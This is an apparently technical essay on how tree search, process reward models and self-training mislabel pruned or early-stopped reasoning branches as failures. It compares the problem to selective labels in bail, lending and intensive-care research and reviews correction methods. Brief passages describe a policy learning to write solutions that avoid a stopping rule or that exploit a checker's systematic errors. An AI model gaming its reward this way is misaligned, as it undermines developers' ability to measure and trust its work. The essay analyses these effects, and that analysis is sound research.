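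A developer may also use the search log to train a value model or a process reward model, with observed outcomes for the surviving branches and "failure" for the pruned ones. For branches with the record $x$, a model that fits these labels well will predict their average, which is

$$P(D = 1 \mid X = x) \times P(Y^* = 1 \mid X = x,\, D = 1).$$

The learned value is the chance that the search follows the branch *and* the branch succeeds. Suppose the search follows 80% of ordinary openings, of which 60% succeed, and 10% of division openings, of which 90% succeed. The learned values will be 48% for ordinary openings and 9% for division. Division succeeded more often when the search followed it, but the new evaluator ranks it far lower, mostly because the old evaluator did.

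Leaving the pruned branches out would give 60% and 90%, but these figures would have the selection bias described earlier. If the search never followed a division opening, leaving those branches out gives the model no direct evidence about division, while counting them as failures gives it false evidence that division never works.

A held-out test from the same log won't reveal the problem. Suppose the developer sets aside some pairs from the table and measures how often a model's ranking agrees with the label. A model that has learned the evaluator's bias ranks familiar pairs correctly and unfamiliar pairs backwards. It agrees with 95% of the familiar labels and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, or 92% overall. A model that always ranks the truly better step first agrees with 95% and 20%, or 80% overall. The biased model therefore scores 12 points higher, and a larger test set from the same search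 would only estimate this misleading gap more precisely. De-Arteaga and her co-authors saw a similar failure when they tested their hotline model on investigated cases alone.

Testing the model on new problems with an answer key avoids this circularity, but the test detects the damage only if enough of the problems are hard to solve without the suppressed method.

### Rewarding a stopped rollout as a failure

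Researchers who stop rollouts early often support the practice with evidence that accuracy held up. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), who compare 80 methods in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that such papers tend to run together:

- The method has an exact guarantee for the intended objective. This requires proof that the cheaper procedure still samples from the intended policy. Some forms of speculative decoding qualify, in which a cheap draft proposes tokens and the policy accepts only those consistent with its own sampling.
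- The method gives an unbiased estimate for a changed objective. The updates are correct on average, but for a goal that the method has altered.
- Quality held up in the experiments. This is evidence about the tested models and tasks, and it doesn't establish that the updates were correct.

Gholipour and colleagues place ESPO, which ends unpromising rollouts and rewards them as failures, under the changed objective. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the intended objective is the probability that a rollout ends correctly. ESPO's objective is the probability that a rollout ends correctly *and* the rule does not stop it. The difference between them is

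$$P(\text{stopped, but would have ended correctly}),$$

which is the 2.7% that Li and colleagues reported, if that figure is a share of all rollouts.

Even a small difference in the objective can affect what the policy learns. The policy can raise its score by solving more problems or by writing solutions that the rule is less likely to stop. Because the rule reacts to improbable tokens, writing to avoid being stopped favors conventional reasoning, even when an unconventional solution would have worked. The objective also keeps changing, because the rule depends on the policy's own probabilities and on a threshold that adjusts during training. The estimate is therefore unbiased only for the rule in use at each update.

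Gholipour and colleagues add that the changed objective makes sense only if a stopped rollout should count as a failure. Showing that an update is unbiased doesn't establish this, because an update can be unbiased for an objective that penalizes sound reasoning. Li and colleagues observed that benchmark quality did not drop with ESPO, which supports the method on the tasks they tried.

*Chain of Preference Optimization* describes its aim as getting the model to write, in a single chain, the path that tree search would prefer. The verdict labels are accurate for that aim because they record what the search preferred. The rise in benchmark scores shows that imitating the search was useful on those tasks, but it doesn't show that the dispreferred steps were bad.

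### Are false rejections the lesser problem?

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that false positives deserve more attention than false negatives. They developed a training method called PRISM to reduce them, and they support it with a theorem about *best-of-N* selection, in which a policy writes $N$ complete solutions and a scorer picks one. The scorer accepts or rejects each solution, and the procedure picks an accepted one if there is any. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $a$ the scorer's false positive rate and $b$ its false negative rate. As $N$ grows, the accuracy of the chosen solution approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

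$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}.$$

If the scorer never rejects a correct solution, $b$ is zero and the limit is $p/(p + (1-p)a)$. With 30% of solutions correct and a false positive rate of 20%, accuracy can't rise above 68%, however many solutions the policy writes. If the scorer never accepts a wrong solution, $a$ is zero and the limit is 100% for any false negative rate below 1, so false negatives only make the procedure slower. For example, if 30% of solutions are correct and the scorer rejects half of those, it accepts only 15% of all solutions, but the chance that it accepts at least one in 32 attempts is above 99%.

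The theorem covers false positives and false negatives separately. When both are present, the formula shows that false negatives also lower the ceiling. With a false positive rate of 20%, rejecting half of the correct solutions lowers the ceiling from 68% to 52%. Real scorers produce many false positives. Agrawal and colleagues found that a leading process reward model accepted 69% of incorrect steps on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, while rejecting only 4% of correct ones.

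In a beam search, false positives can also cause false rejections, because a flawed step with an inflated score can take a sound step's place in the beam.

The theorem also concerns one problem at a time, and an average false negative rate can hide problems on which the scorer rejects every correct solution. If that happens on one problem in ten and the scorer makes no errors on the rest, the average may look low, but more attempts still won't help on that tenth of the problems.

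The theorem also assumes that $p$ stays fixed, and training removes that assumption. In best-of-N selection, wrongly rejecting a solution has no effect on the next attempt. Once the rejection becomes a "bad" label, training can make similar solutions rarer. If $p$ falls from 30% to 10%, a policy needs 29 attempts instead of 9 for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution. If the policy can keep trying and a perfect scorer is available, this only delays success. But developers train on search trees largely so that the model can answer without a search, and when a model answers only once, a lower $p$ means lower accuracy.

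The experiments suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives in training too. Gupta and Joshi quote results from Rad and colleagues for two checkers with the same $J$ of 0.3. Accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a clean checker. The checker with mostly false negatives still lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

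PRISM trades more false negatives for fewer false positives. On PRMBench, it lowered the false positive rate from 69% to 47% but raised the false negative rate from 4% to 13%. When Agrawal and colleagues used it to supply rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% using the original reward model, though accuracy was slightly lower on two of the six benchmarks. The GSM8K gain may not show that PRISM provides a good reward. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.11% to 31.16% in a run with a process reward model, and the final score rounds to the 31.2% reported for the original reward model. If this is the same run, PRISM reduced the damage from a bad reward, but accuracy still fell from 71.11% to 42.5%.

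The benchmark gains from verdict labels are harder to dismiss because they come from training on rejections. But we would also expect gains if most pairs were in the right order and some were not. Suppose 80% of the problems in a benchmark suit a familiar method and 20% need an unfamiliar one. Training raises accuracy on the first group from 50% to 60% and lowers it on the second from 30% to 20%. The overall score rises from 46% to 52%, even though the model solves a third fewer of the problems that need the unfamiliar method.

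Gupta and Joshi describe a real case of this kind, in models trained on rewards they generated themselves. Single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose, but across three models, training led to a loss of the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and a gain on only 0.7%.

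## Do further rounds of self-improvement correct the error?

A wrong "bad" label would do little lasting harm if the next search corrected it. To do that, the search must try the rejected method again, and a small model with invented numbers shows how it might not.

The policy starts 70% of its attempts with method A and 30% with method B. It reaches the right answer 60% of the time from A and 70% of the time from B. The evaluator correctly estimates A's success rate at 60% but puts B's at 40%. Because the search follows only branches with an estimate of at least 50%, it follows every A branch and no B branch, so the log contains no B outcomes that could show the 40% estimate is too low. Training then shifts the policy toward A. If each round halves the odds of proposing B, B's share of attempts falls from 30% to about 18% after one round, 10% after two and 5% after three.

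As noted earlier, benchmark scores can rise despite such a loss. Counting false rejections would also be misleading, because the count falls even though the evaluator is as wrong about B as it was at the start. Among 1,000 proposals, the first search prunes 210 B branches that would have succeeded (70% of 300), and the fourth prunes only about 36 because there are fewer B branches to reject. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning. A checker's error rates stay constant during training if its errors are random, but they can change if the errors are systematic, because the model learns to avoid or trigger them.

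Repairing the evaluator at that stage helps less than it would have at the start. With ten proposals per problem, B appears at least once for 97% of problems in the first round and for only 41% in the fourth.

### Three ways to update the evaluator

A developer who repeats the loop can leave the evaluator unchanged or retrain it on the new search data. The retraining can use only the branches that reached an answer, or it can also include the pruned branches, labelled as failures. The table gives the resulting estimates for B, both with the usual cut-off and when the search follows a random 10% of the B branches it would otherwise prune.

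| Evaluator | Search follows no B branches | Search follows a random 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Stays at 40% | Stays at 40% |
| Retrained on survivors' outcomes | No direct evidence, so the estimate may drift either way | Moves toward 70% |
| Retrained on survivors, with pruned branches as failures | Falls toward 0% | Falls toward 7% |

A fixed evaluator can't correct the error, because outcomes don't change its estimates. An evaluator retrained on survivors can correct it once some B branches reach an answer. This might happen by accident if A's successes raise the estimates for openings in general, including B's, which may then pass the cut-off. B's own outcomes will then bring its estimate to 70%. If B's estimate falls instead, no outcome will correct it.

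Counting pruned branches as failures makes recovery much harder. B works 70% of the time, so if the search follows a share $q$ of the B branches, the retrained evaluator learns a value of $0.7q$. That value reaches the 50% cut-off only if the search already follows at least 71% of the B branches.

Delay also makes it less certain that the evaluator retrained on survivors will recover. Following 10% of the B branches produces 30 outcomes per 1,000 proposals in the first round and about five in the fourth. If fewer than half of those outcomes were successes, they would suggest that B belongs below the cut-off. The chance of this is under 1% with 30 outcomes and 16% with five.

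### Learning only from what one accepts

Computer scientists have studied this kind of one-sided feedback since Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) described it in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner only finds out about the first kind.

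This asymmetry appears directly in the number of mistakes. Suppose that a learner with full feedback would make at most $M_+$ false acceptances and $M_-$ false rejections. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, quote the result of Helmbold and colleagues that a modified learner with one-sided feedback can limit its expected mistakes over $T$ apples to

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

If $M_+ = 10$ and $M_- = 4$, a learner with full feedback makes at most 14 mistakes, however long the series is. With one-sided feedback, the limit is 410 mistakes in 10,000 apples and 4,010 in a million. The limit keeps growing, but as a share of apples it falls from 4.1% to 0.4%. To stay within it, the learner has to keep tasting some apples that it predicts are rotten.

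Two examples from Raman and colleagues show why the direction of the error matters. If exactly one kind of apple is bad, the learner can taste everything and will make one mistake. If there are unlimited kinds and exactly one is good, even the best learner's expected mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$. Learning is therefore harder when good methods are rare than when bad ones are.

The method of Helmbold and colleagues chooses at random when to taste a suspect apple, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can also succeed without randomness. The bound above assumes that some rule available to the learner labels every apple correctly, but no rule can do this for branches that succeed 70% of the time. For noisy labels, Raman and colleagues prove a similar limit on how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best available rule.

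In apple tasting, the learner's choices don't affect which apples arrive, but in the self-improvement loop, training changes what the policy proposes. Once the policy stops proposing B, the loop makes no more mistakes about B, so it would look successful if judged by its number of mistakes.

### Why retraining a fixed cut-off can stall

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied a lender that retrains on its own approvals. In one simulation, a new bank needs at least 70% of its loans to be repaid. It first approves everyone above a cut-off credit score, then fits a model to the repayments and uses the model to decide whom to approve. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was useless for making a profit, and collecting more data under the same cut-off would not have helped.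 Some lower cut-offs led to nearly optimal rules.

They also prove that a sequence of retrained rules never reaches the best rule if the first rule is too strict and no update accepts a kind of applicant that the previous rule rejected. Many learning algorithms meet the second condition in practice, because they change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If all of a strict lender's borrowers repay, the lender's rule makes no errors on that data and stays the same.

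The remedy is an *exploring* rule, as Kilbertus and colleagues call it, which creates overlap by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Given enough data, a learner using inverse probability weighting can then get arbitrarily close to the best rule. A non-random rule, such as approving every $n$-th applicant, can also work. Another version accepts everyone above the cut-off and gives those below it a chance of approval that shrinks as their scores get lower. This version would be easy to copy in a tree search.

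Exploring does not have to reduce total benefit. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of parole decisions with records of offenders from Broward County, Florida. The fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but after 100 rounds the exploring rules had produced more total benefit, even counting the losses from their early experiments. The simulation treated the recorded rearrests as the truth, although Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that those records have selective labels too.

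In a self-improvement loop, the evaluator also affects which cases arrive next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this feedback together with selective labels. A lender publishes a model, the population changes in response, and the lender sees everyone's features but only the accepted applicants' repayments. The lender then retrains the model and repeats the process. The goal is a *stable* model, one that is the best fit to the population it produces. When repayments are known for everyone, repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the population responds weakly enough.

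Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining only on accepted applicants can lead to the possible model farthest from the stable one, even if the population never changes. In their example, every applicant would repay. The feature $x$ is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest, and the lender approves anyone whose score $\theta x$ is at least zero. If all repayments were known, the best $\theta$ would be zero, which approves everyone. But any positive $\theta$ rejects the applicants with $x = -1$. The remaining 10% all repay, which pushes $\theta$ up to its maximum. The lender never observes a default, and each round of data makes it more confident in a rule that rejects 90% of the applicants who would repay.

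The proposed solution assigns each rejected applicant a range for the chance of repayment and trains against the worst case within that range. Under the same conditions as before, and if the ranges are correct, the model stays within a limited distance of the stable one. This distance shrinks as the ranges narrow, although the proof doesn't show that the retraining ever settles. In simulated lending, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants, this method came closer to the stable model than the other methods that had no repayment outcomes for rejected applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did hardly better than training on only the latest approvals, because the earlier data also lacked those outcomes.

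The ranges narrowed to an average width of about 8 percentage points, but this depended on knowing a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn this limit from the accepted cases. In another experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The proof is at most a guide for language models, because the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its weights.

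### Forecasts that help cause the outcome

A rejection in bail or lending leaves an outcome unknown, but a pessimistic forecast in intensive care can cause the outcome it predicted. If doctors expect a comatose patient never to recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the forecast but doesn't show whether the patient could have recovered. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), withdrawal of life support or another fatal event made it impossible to know whether they could have recovered.

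Earlier studies often counted patients whose doctors had limited treatment as failures to recover. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained on those labels mostly learns when doctors limited treatment in the past. Doctors who relied on the model would withdraw treatment from similar patients, and those patients' deaths would then count as further evidence for the model. An evaluator retrained on data that counts pruned branches as failures has the same problem.

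At first, the evaluator's forecast comes true only in the records. A pruned B branch is recorded as a failure, even though the policy could still finish it 70% of the time. After several rounds, the policy could lose practice at the later steps of method B, and its success rate might really fall from 70% to below 50%. Rollouts from the new policy would then support the evaluator's low estimate, and only rollouts from the older policy could show that the estimate had once been wrong.

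### What lets a rejected method back in

Some searches return to branches that look poor. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that searches over versions of a prompt and chooses which one to extend by its average reward plus a bonus for versions it has tried less often. The bonus lets the search go back to an earlier version. A similar bonus could lead a search to try method B again, provided the bonus doesn't depend on the policy. In the Monte Carlo search of Xie and colleagues, described earlier, the bonus is larger for steps that are more probable under the policy, so it would shrink as training made B less probable.

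Noise in the evaluator's ratings can also help correct the error. Suppose single ratings of B average 40% and follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of them will exceed the cut-off of 50%. If the developer averages nine independent ratings, the share falls to about 0.1%. The averaged score is more precise and therefore better for choosing branches, but it makes a systematic error nearly permanent.

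If an evaluator generalizes well enough to learn from A's outcomes why some openings work, it may revise its view of B without luck, even if it has never followed a B branch. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adds deliberate optimism to this process. When the model would reject a case, the method can retrain a copy of the model with that case labeled as a success, and accept the case if the copy now predicts success. The invented success makes little difference when the data contain many similar failures. In tests on three ordinary classification tasks, the method was three to five times as likely to accept a wrongly rejected case as a rightly rejected one.

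Pacchiano and colleagues observe that a lender's false acceptances correct themselves, because the lender eventually sees the defaults. This correction requires a real outcome. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyzes a loop in which a model trains on the outputs a verifier accepts, with no answer key. Such a loop removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the rest. For the same reason, following more B branches helps only if something other than the evaluator checks their final answers.

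Fresh rollouts in each round provide such checks when an answer key exists. *Search-E1* (2026) describes a loop for models that answer questions with a search engine. Each round samples new complete attempts from the current policy and scores them by their final answers. Questions with no correct attempt stay in the next round, so the policy can try them again. But rollouts from the start of a problem test only what the policy still proposes, and a policy that proposes B 5% of the time will rarely test it. An audit rollout starts from a stored B branch, so it tests B even if the policy rarely proposes it.

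### What multi-round experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have measured how many pruned branches would have succeeded over successive rounds. Studies instead track the variety of solutions or *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A fall in pass@k for large $k$ suggests that the model has lost some of its rarer ways of reaching correct answers.

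The closest study is *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answered GSM8K questions, judged their own answers, trained on the ones they accepted, and repeated the process. At first, the accepted answers were more accurate than the full set, but this advantage almost disappeared within two or three rounds at every model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ and fell for large $k$.

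Song and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to recognize rare correct answers, which is the mechanism in the loop model. But they didn't count how many correct answers were rejected, and repeated training on a model's own most common answers could also explain the result.

The decline does not always occur. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that three rounds of self-training raised the single-attempt accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on a set of logic puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model got better at producing solutions it could already find, without a measurable loss of coverage. It could still have lost a solution method, because pass@32 stays the same if another method solves the same puzzles.

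Direct measurements of variety also give mixed results. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that the variety of both correct and incorrect answers fell steadily under three methods of repeated self-training. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), variety rose for two rounds and then leveled off or dipped slightly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting points and found no consistent loss of variety, since pass@k usually improved along with single-attempt accuracy. *DIVE* (2025) reports that its method for preserving variety gained a growing lead over ordinary self-improvement as the rounds continued.

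Counting different wordings or equations doesn't directly track methods. *REI* (2026) groups ideas into families, using past improvements from a public "speedrun" project. In a 30-round simulation, a model trained only to maximize reward concentrated on one family and spent about nine rounds on families with no improvements left to find. A model trained to keep a broader range continued to find improvements in several families. The simulation replayed known results and used already trained models to choose ideas, so it shows the harm of a narrow range of methods, but not how repeated pruning creates one.

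The best evidence that a loop can keep improving comes from loops that check finished work accurately. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write small computer games and kept only those that launched without errors. Over three rounds, the share of working games on unfamiliar types of task rose from 8.8% to 42.2%, and the share of those tasks with at least one working game in 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), which used an exact checker, also found gains in every round, but they shrank. Pass@8 rose by 7.2 points and then 1.9 on easier problems, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on harder ones.

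Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when the checker rejects correct solutions. In a programming experiment, they hid three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem and kept the number of training examples the same. This changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.03 points, whereas replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong solutions lowered it by 1.58 points. But the hidden solutions were only left out of training, and every problem kept some correct ones. When they switched to reinforcement learning, which also learns from rejected attempts, the false rejections pushed the model away from solutions that had passed the tests.

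## Which methods from bail and lending carry over to search?

Further rounds of training do not reliably fix an evaluator that gets no feedback on the branches it rejects. Researchers who study courts and lenders also lack outcomes for refused cases, and they can't rerun those cases, so they have developed other methods. Methods that compare decision-makers of different strictness carry over well to search. They often work better there than in court, because a developer can choose the evaluators, assign branches to them at random, and rerun any of them on old branches. Other methods use a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes. These are easy to copy but tend to fail on branches that an evaluator always rejects.

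D'Amour encountered the basic asymmetry as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that hoped to improve its microlending decisions with machine learning. Repayment records showed whether the model would have been right to refuse applicants whom the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had refused, so the company couldn't check whether the model would have been right to approve them. A log can therefore be used to test a rule that is stricter than the one that produced it, but not a more lenient one.

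### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, built a method called *contraction* on this asymmetry. For bail, it works as follows:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
2. Rank the defendants whom this judge released by the risk that the new model predicts for them.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left matches the release rate of the stricter rule.
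4. Count how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear, and divide by all the defendants the judge saw, including those detained.

In a search, the lenient judge becomes a lenient evaluator. Suppose it follows 700 of 1,000 branches, of which 420 reach the right answer, and a developer wants to know what a stricter rule that follows 500 would do. Contraction removes the 200 followed branches that the stricter rule scores lowest. With invented counts, the result might be:

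| | Branches | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Only the lenient evaluator follows | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| Both prune | 300 | unknown | unknown |

The stricter rule lowers the number of wrong answers from 280 to 150 per 1,000 branches, but it also makes at least 70 false rejections. If the developer marked all 500 branches that this rule prunes as bad, at least 14% of those labels would be wrong. The share could be as high as 74%, because nobody knows how the 300 branches that both rules prune would have ended.

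Lakkaraju and her co-authors designed contraction to work even when unrecorded factors influence both the decision and the outcome. They tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Contraction uses only cases that went ahead, so it doesn't require a model of the missing outcomes. However, the judges must differ in leniency, and defendants must be assigned to judges at random so that the lenient judge's defendants resemble everyone else's.

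Contraction also assumes that the stricter rule would reject nearly everyone the lenient judge detained. Suppose the stricter rule in the search example rates division shortcuts highly and would give 40 of its 500 places to branches that the lenient evaluator pruned. Contraction fills those places with 40 other branches that the rule would prune, so the 15% failure rate is measured on a different set of branches from the one the rule would follow.

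Nobody can check this in court, because nobody knows how a second judge would have ruled on the same defendant. D'Amour points out that software differs from people because an analyst can rerun it on past cases. A developer can run the stricter evaluator on all 1,000 stored branches and see which 500 it would follow. If 40 of them have no outcome, the failure rate is uncertain by 4 percentage points, and rollouts from those 40 would remove that uncertainty. Random assignment is also unnecessary, because both evaluators score the same branches.

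This lets a developer use contraction to choose a cut-off with little compute. The developer can run one search with a very low cut-off on a sample of problems, then calculate how many right answers each higher cut-off would have lost. The calculation can't cover branches that fell below the cut-off used in the search.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges, using about 758,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. They then simulated jailing defendants according to the model's predictions. To deal with the missing outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed, they relied partly on the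 almost random assignment of cases, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

In one simulation, crime, which here mainly means failure to appear, fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the share in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

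Contraction alone cannot support the 24.7% figure. To lower crime without jailing more people, the algorithm has to jail some defendants whom judges released and release some whom judges jailed. The data show how the first group behaved, but researchers have to make an assumption about the second, such as that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. An equivalent claim in search would be that a new evaluator finds more right answers while following the same number of branches. A developer could test this directly by running rollouts from the branches that only the new evaluator would follow.

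Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts. A judge who worries most about violent crime, for example, may jail a defendant with a low predicted risk without making a prediction error. This problem is smaller in mathematics, where usually only the final answer matters, than in the search-assisted question answering described earlier, where a bad retrieval can lead to a right answer.

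Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting the risk of misconduct from a defendant's characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. These mistakes are more like an evaluator's consistent bias against division than random noise.

### Assigning branches to evaluators at random

If cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers, researchers can learn something about the missing outcomes from differences between the decision-makers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) applies this idea in an experiment that gives the human decision-maker an AI system's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. A person makes every decision, so researchers can use the design even where the law forbids automated decisions.

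A developer could randomize evaluators in the same way. Suppose 2,000 branches go at random to either the lenient or the stricter evaluator, 1,000 to each, and the results match the earlier example. The lenient evaluator follows 700 branches and finds 420 right answers, and the stricter one follows 500 and finds 350. Let $N$ be the unknown number of branches per 1,000 that would succeed. Because the split was random, $N$ is about the same in both groups. The difference in false rejections is

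$$(N - 350) - (N - 420) = 70.$$

The unknown number cancels out, so the developer learns that the stricter evaluator makes about 70 more false rejections per 1,000 branches, but not how many either one makes. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 43 in either direction.

The stricter evaluator also follows 130 fewer wrong branches, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false rejection is as bad as following a wrong branch, the stricter evaluator is better. If it is twice as bad, the lenient one is slightly better, because its 70 fewer false rejections then count as 140. D'Amour recommends weighing the two harms openly, since different people may bear them. In lending, the bank loses money on a default, whereas the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal.

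For an evaluator that has never controlled a search, Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only a range. D'Amour shows that its width depends on the share of cases that the new system would let through but the old one stopped. Data from two old systems can narrow the range more than data from the more lenient one alone, which is what contraction uses. With human decision-makers, analysts lose part of this benefit because they can't tell which cases both would have approved. In search, they can find out by rerunning both evaluators. Suppose a new evaluator would follow 400 branches, of which the lenient evaluator prunes 100 and another prunes 120, with 30 pruned by both. Only those 30 are of a kind that neither existing evaluator would follow.

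When one evaluator is a more lenient version of the other, contraction on the same branches is more precise than a random split. Randomization is more useful when evaluators disagree in both directions, or when a person makes some of the decisions.

#### Estimating the success rate of all branches

Chen and colleagues try to recover the missing success rate itself, using the assignment to a decision-maker as an *instrument*. An instrument is something that affects whether a case goes ahead but has no other connection with its outcome. In the notation used earlier, let $Z$ be the decision-maker, and let $D$ be 1 if the case went ahead. For cases with the record $x$, they estimate the chance of success as

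$$P(Y^* = 1 \mid X = x) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(DY,\, Z \mid X = x)}{\operatorname{Cov}(D,\, Z \mid X = x)},$$

where $DY$ is 1 if the case went ahead and succeeded, and 0 otherwise. With two evaluators, this is the difference in the share of branches that they follow to a right answer, divided by the difference in the share that they follow at all. In the example, it gives

$$\frac{0.42 - 0.35}{0.70 - 0.50} = 35\%.$$

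The 35% is the success rate of the 200 branches on which the evaluators disagree. Both evaluators follow the most promising branches and prune the least promising, so neither group affects the result. The 35% can't be the success rate of all branches, because the lenient evaluator alone found right answers in 42% of them.

Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct exactly when, among cases with the same record, the assignment's effect on a case's chance of going ahead is uncorrelated with the case's chance of success. They consider this condition too strong for many applications and derive ranges that don't require it. In a search with two cut-offs, the condition holds if the record includes the score. For branches with a score between the cut-offs, the assignment alone decides whether the search follows them, so the formula gives the right success rate. For branches below both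 cut-offs, the assignment makes no difference, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Economists sometimes extrapolate across many decision-makers to estimate outcomes in such cases. Suppose a third evaluator follows only 300 branches per 1,000 and finds 240 right answers. Going from 300 to 500 branches adds 110 right answers, so 55% of the extra branches succeed. Going from 500 to 700 adds 70, or 35%. If the rate continues to fall at this pace, 15% of the next 200 branches will succeed and none of the last 100 will. About 10% of the lenient evaluator's 300 pruned branches would then be false rejections. If the rate instead stays at 35%, the share would be 35%. Data from the three evaluators can't show which estimate is right, and both could be too low if the lowest-scoring branches include many division shortcuts.

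#### What random assignment does not guarantee

This comparison also requires the more lenient evaluator to be more lenient toward both good and bad branches. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a counterexample with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable is also the most accurate. Per 1,000 cases, this judge finds 570 negligent and 20 careful people liable, while the judge who finds the fewest people liable does so for 330 negligent and 180 careful people. With the same numbers in a search, one evaluator would follow 590 branches and find 570 right answers, and another would follow 510 and find 330. Dividing the 240 extra right answers by the 80 extra branches, as in the previous example, would give an impossible success rate of 300%.

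An impossible result reveals the problem, but a smaller difference in skill could produce a believable wrong answer, and court records would contain no clear sign of it. In tree search, a developer can avoid the problem by using one evaluator with two cut-offs, since the lower cut-off admits everything that the higher one does. With two different evaluators, a developer can check for the problem by scoring the same branches with both and looking for any that only the stricter one would follow.

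Two features of tree search can also spoil the comparison. In a beam, letting one branch through pushes out another, so the groups are no longer separate. Also, an evaluator that keeps choosing among later steps helps determine the final answer, so a better evaluator could make its own branches succeed more often. This would violate the requirement that the assignment affect the outcome only by letting the branch continue. Neither problem arises if the evaluator decides once, using a cut-off, whether a branch continues, and ordinary rollouts from the policy then finish it.

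### Trusting evaluators where they agree

Decision-makers who disagree provide outcomes for comparison, but some cases never go ahead, whoever decides. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes accepting the experts' judgement for these cases. Its procedure first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are always on record. If the predicted chance that a case goes ahead is below a small threshold, the procedure assumes the experts were right and fills in the outcome they expected. It leaves the other missing outcomes blank and can correct for them with weights.

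De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova tried this on the child maltreatment hotline data described earlier, with a threshold of 5%. On the original data, filling in outcomes made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because the call workers rejected few referrals consistently enough to meet the threshold. On the altered version, where the model trained only on investigated cases had failed to generalize, filling in outcomes improved performance considerably. But the alteration had made every rejection correct, so the experiment shows that the method helps when the experts are right but doesn't measure how often they are right.

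In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extend the method to records in which only one expert saw each case. They estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction. They treat a confident prediction as agreement among the experts if it depends on many of them, but not if it depends on one or two. In the hotline data, the method was better at identifying children whose risk the call workers had recognized but whose cases did not end in removal from the home.

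Agreement among evaluators is easier to measure in search, because any number of them can score the same branch. A developer could mark a branch as bad only if all the evaluators reject it, and leave the other pruned branches out of the training data. This is more cautious than using ordinary verdict labels, and it works well if the evaluators make independent mistakes.

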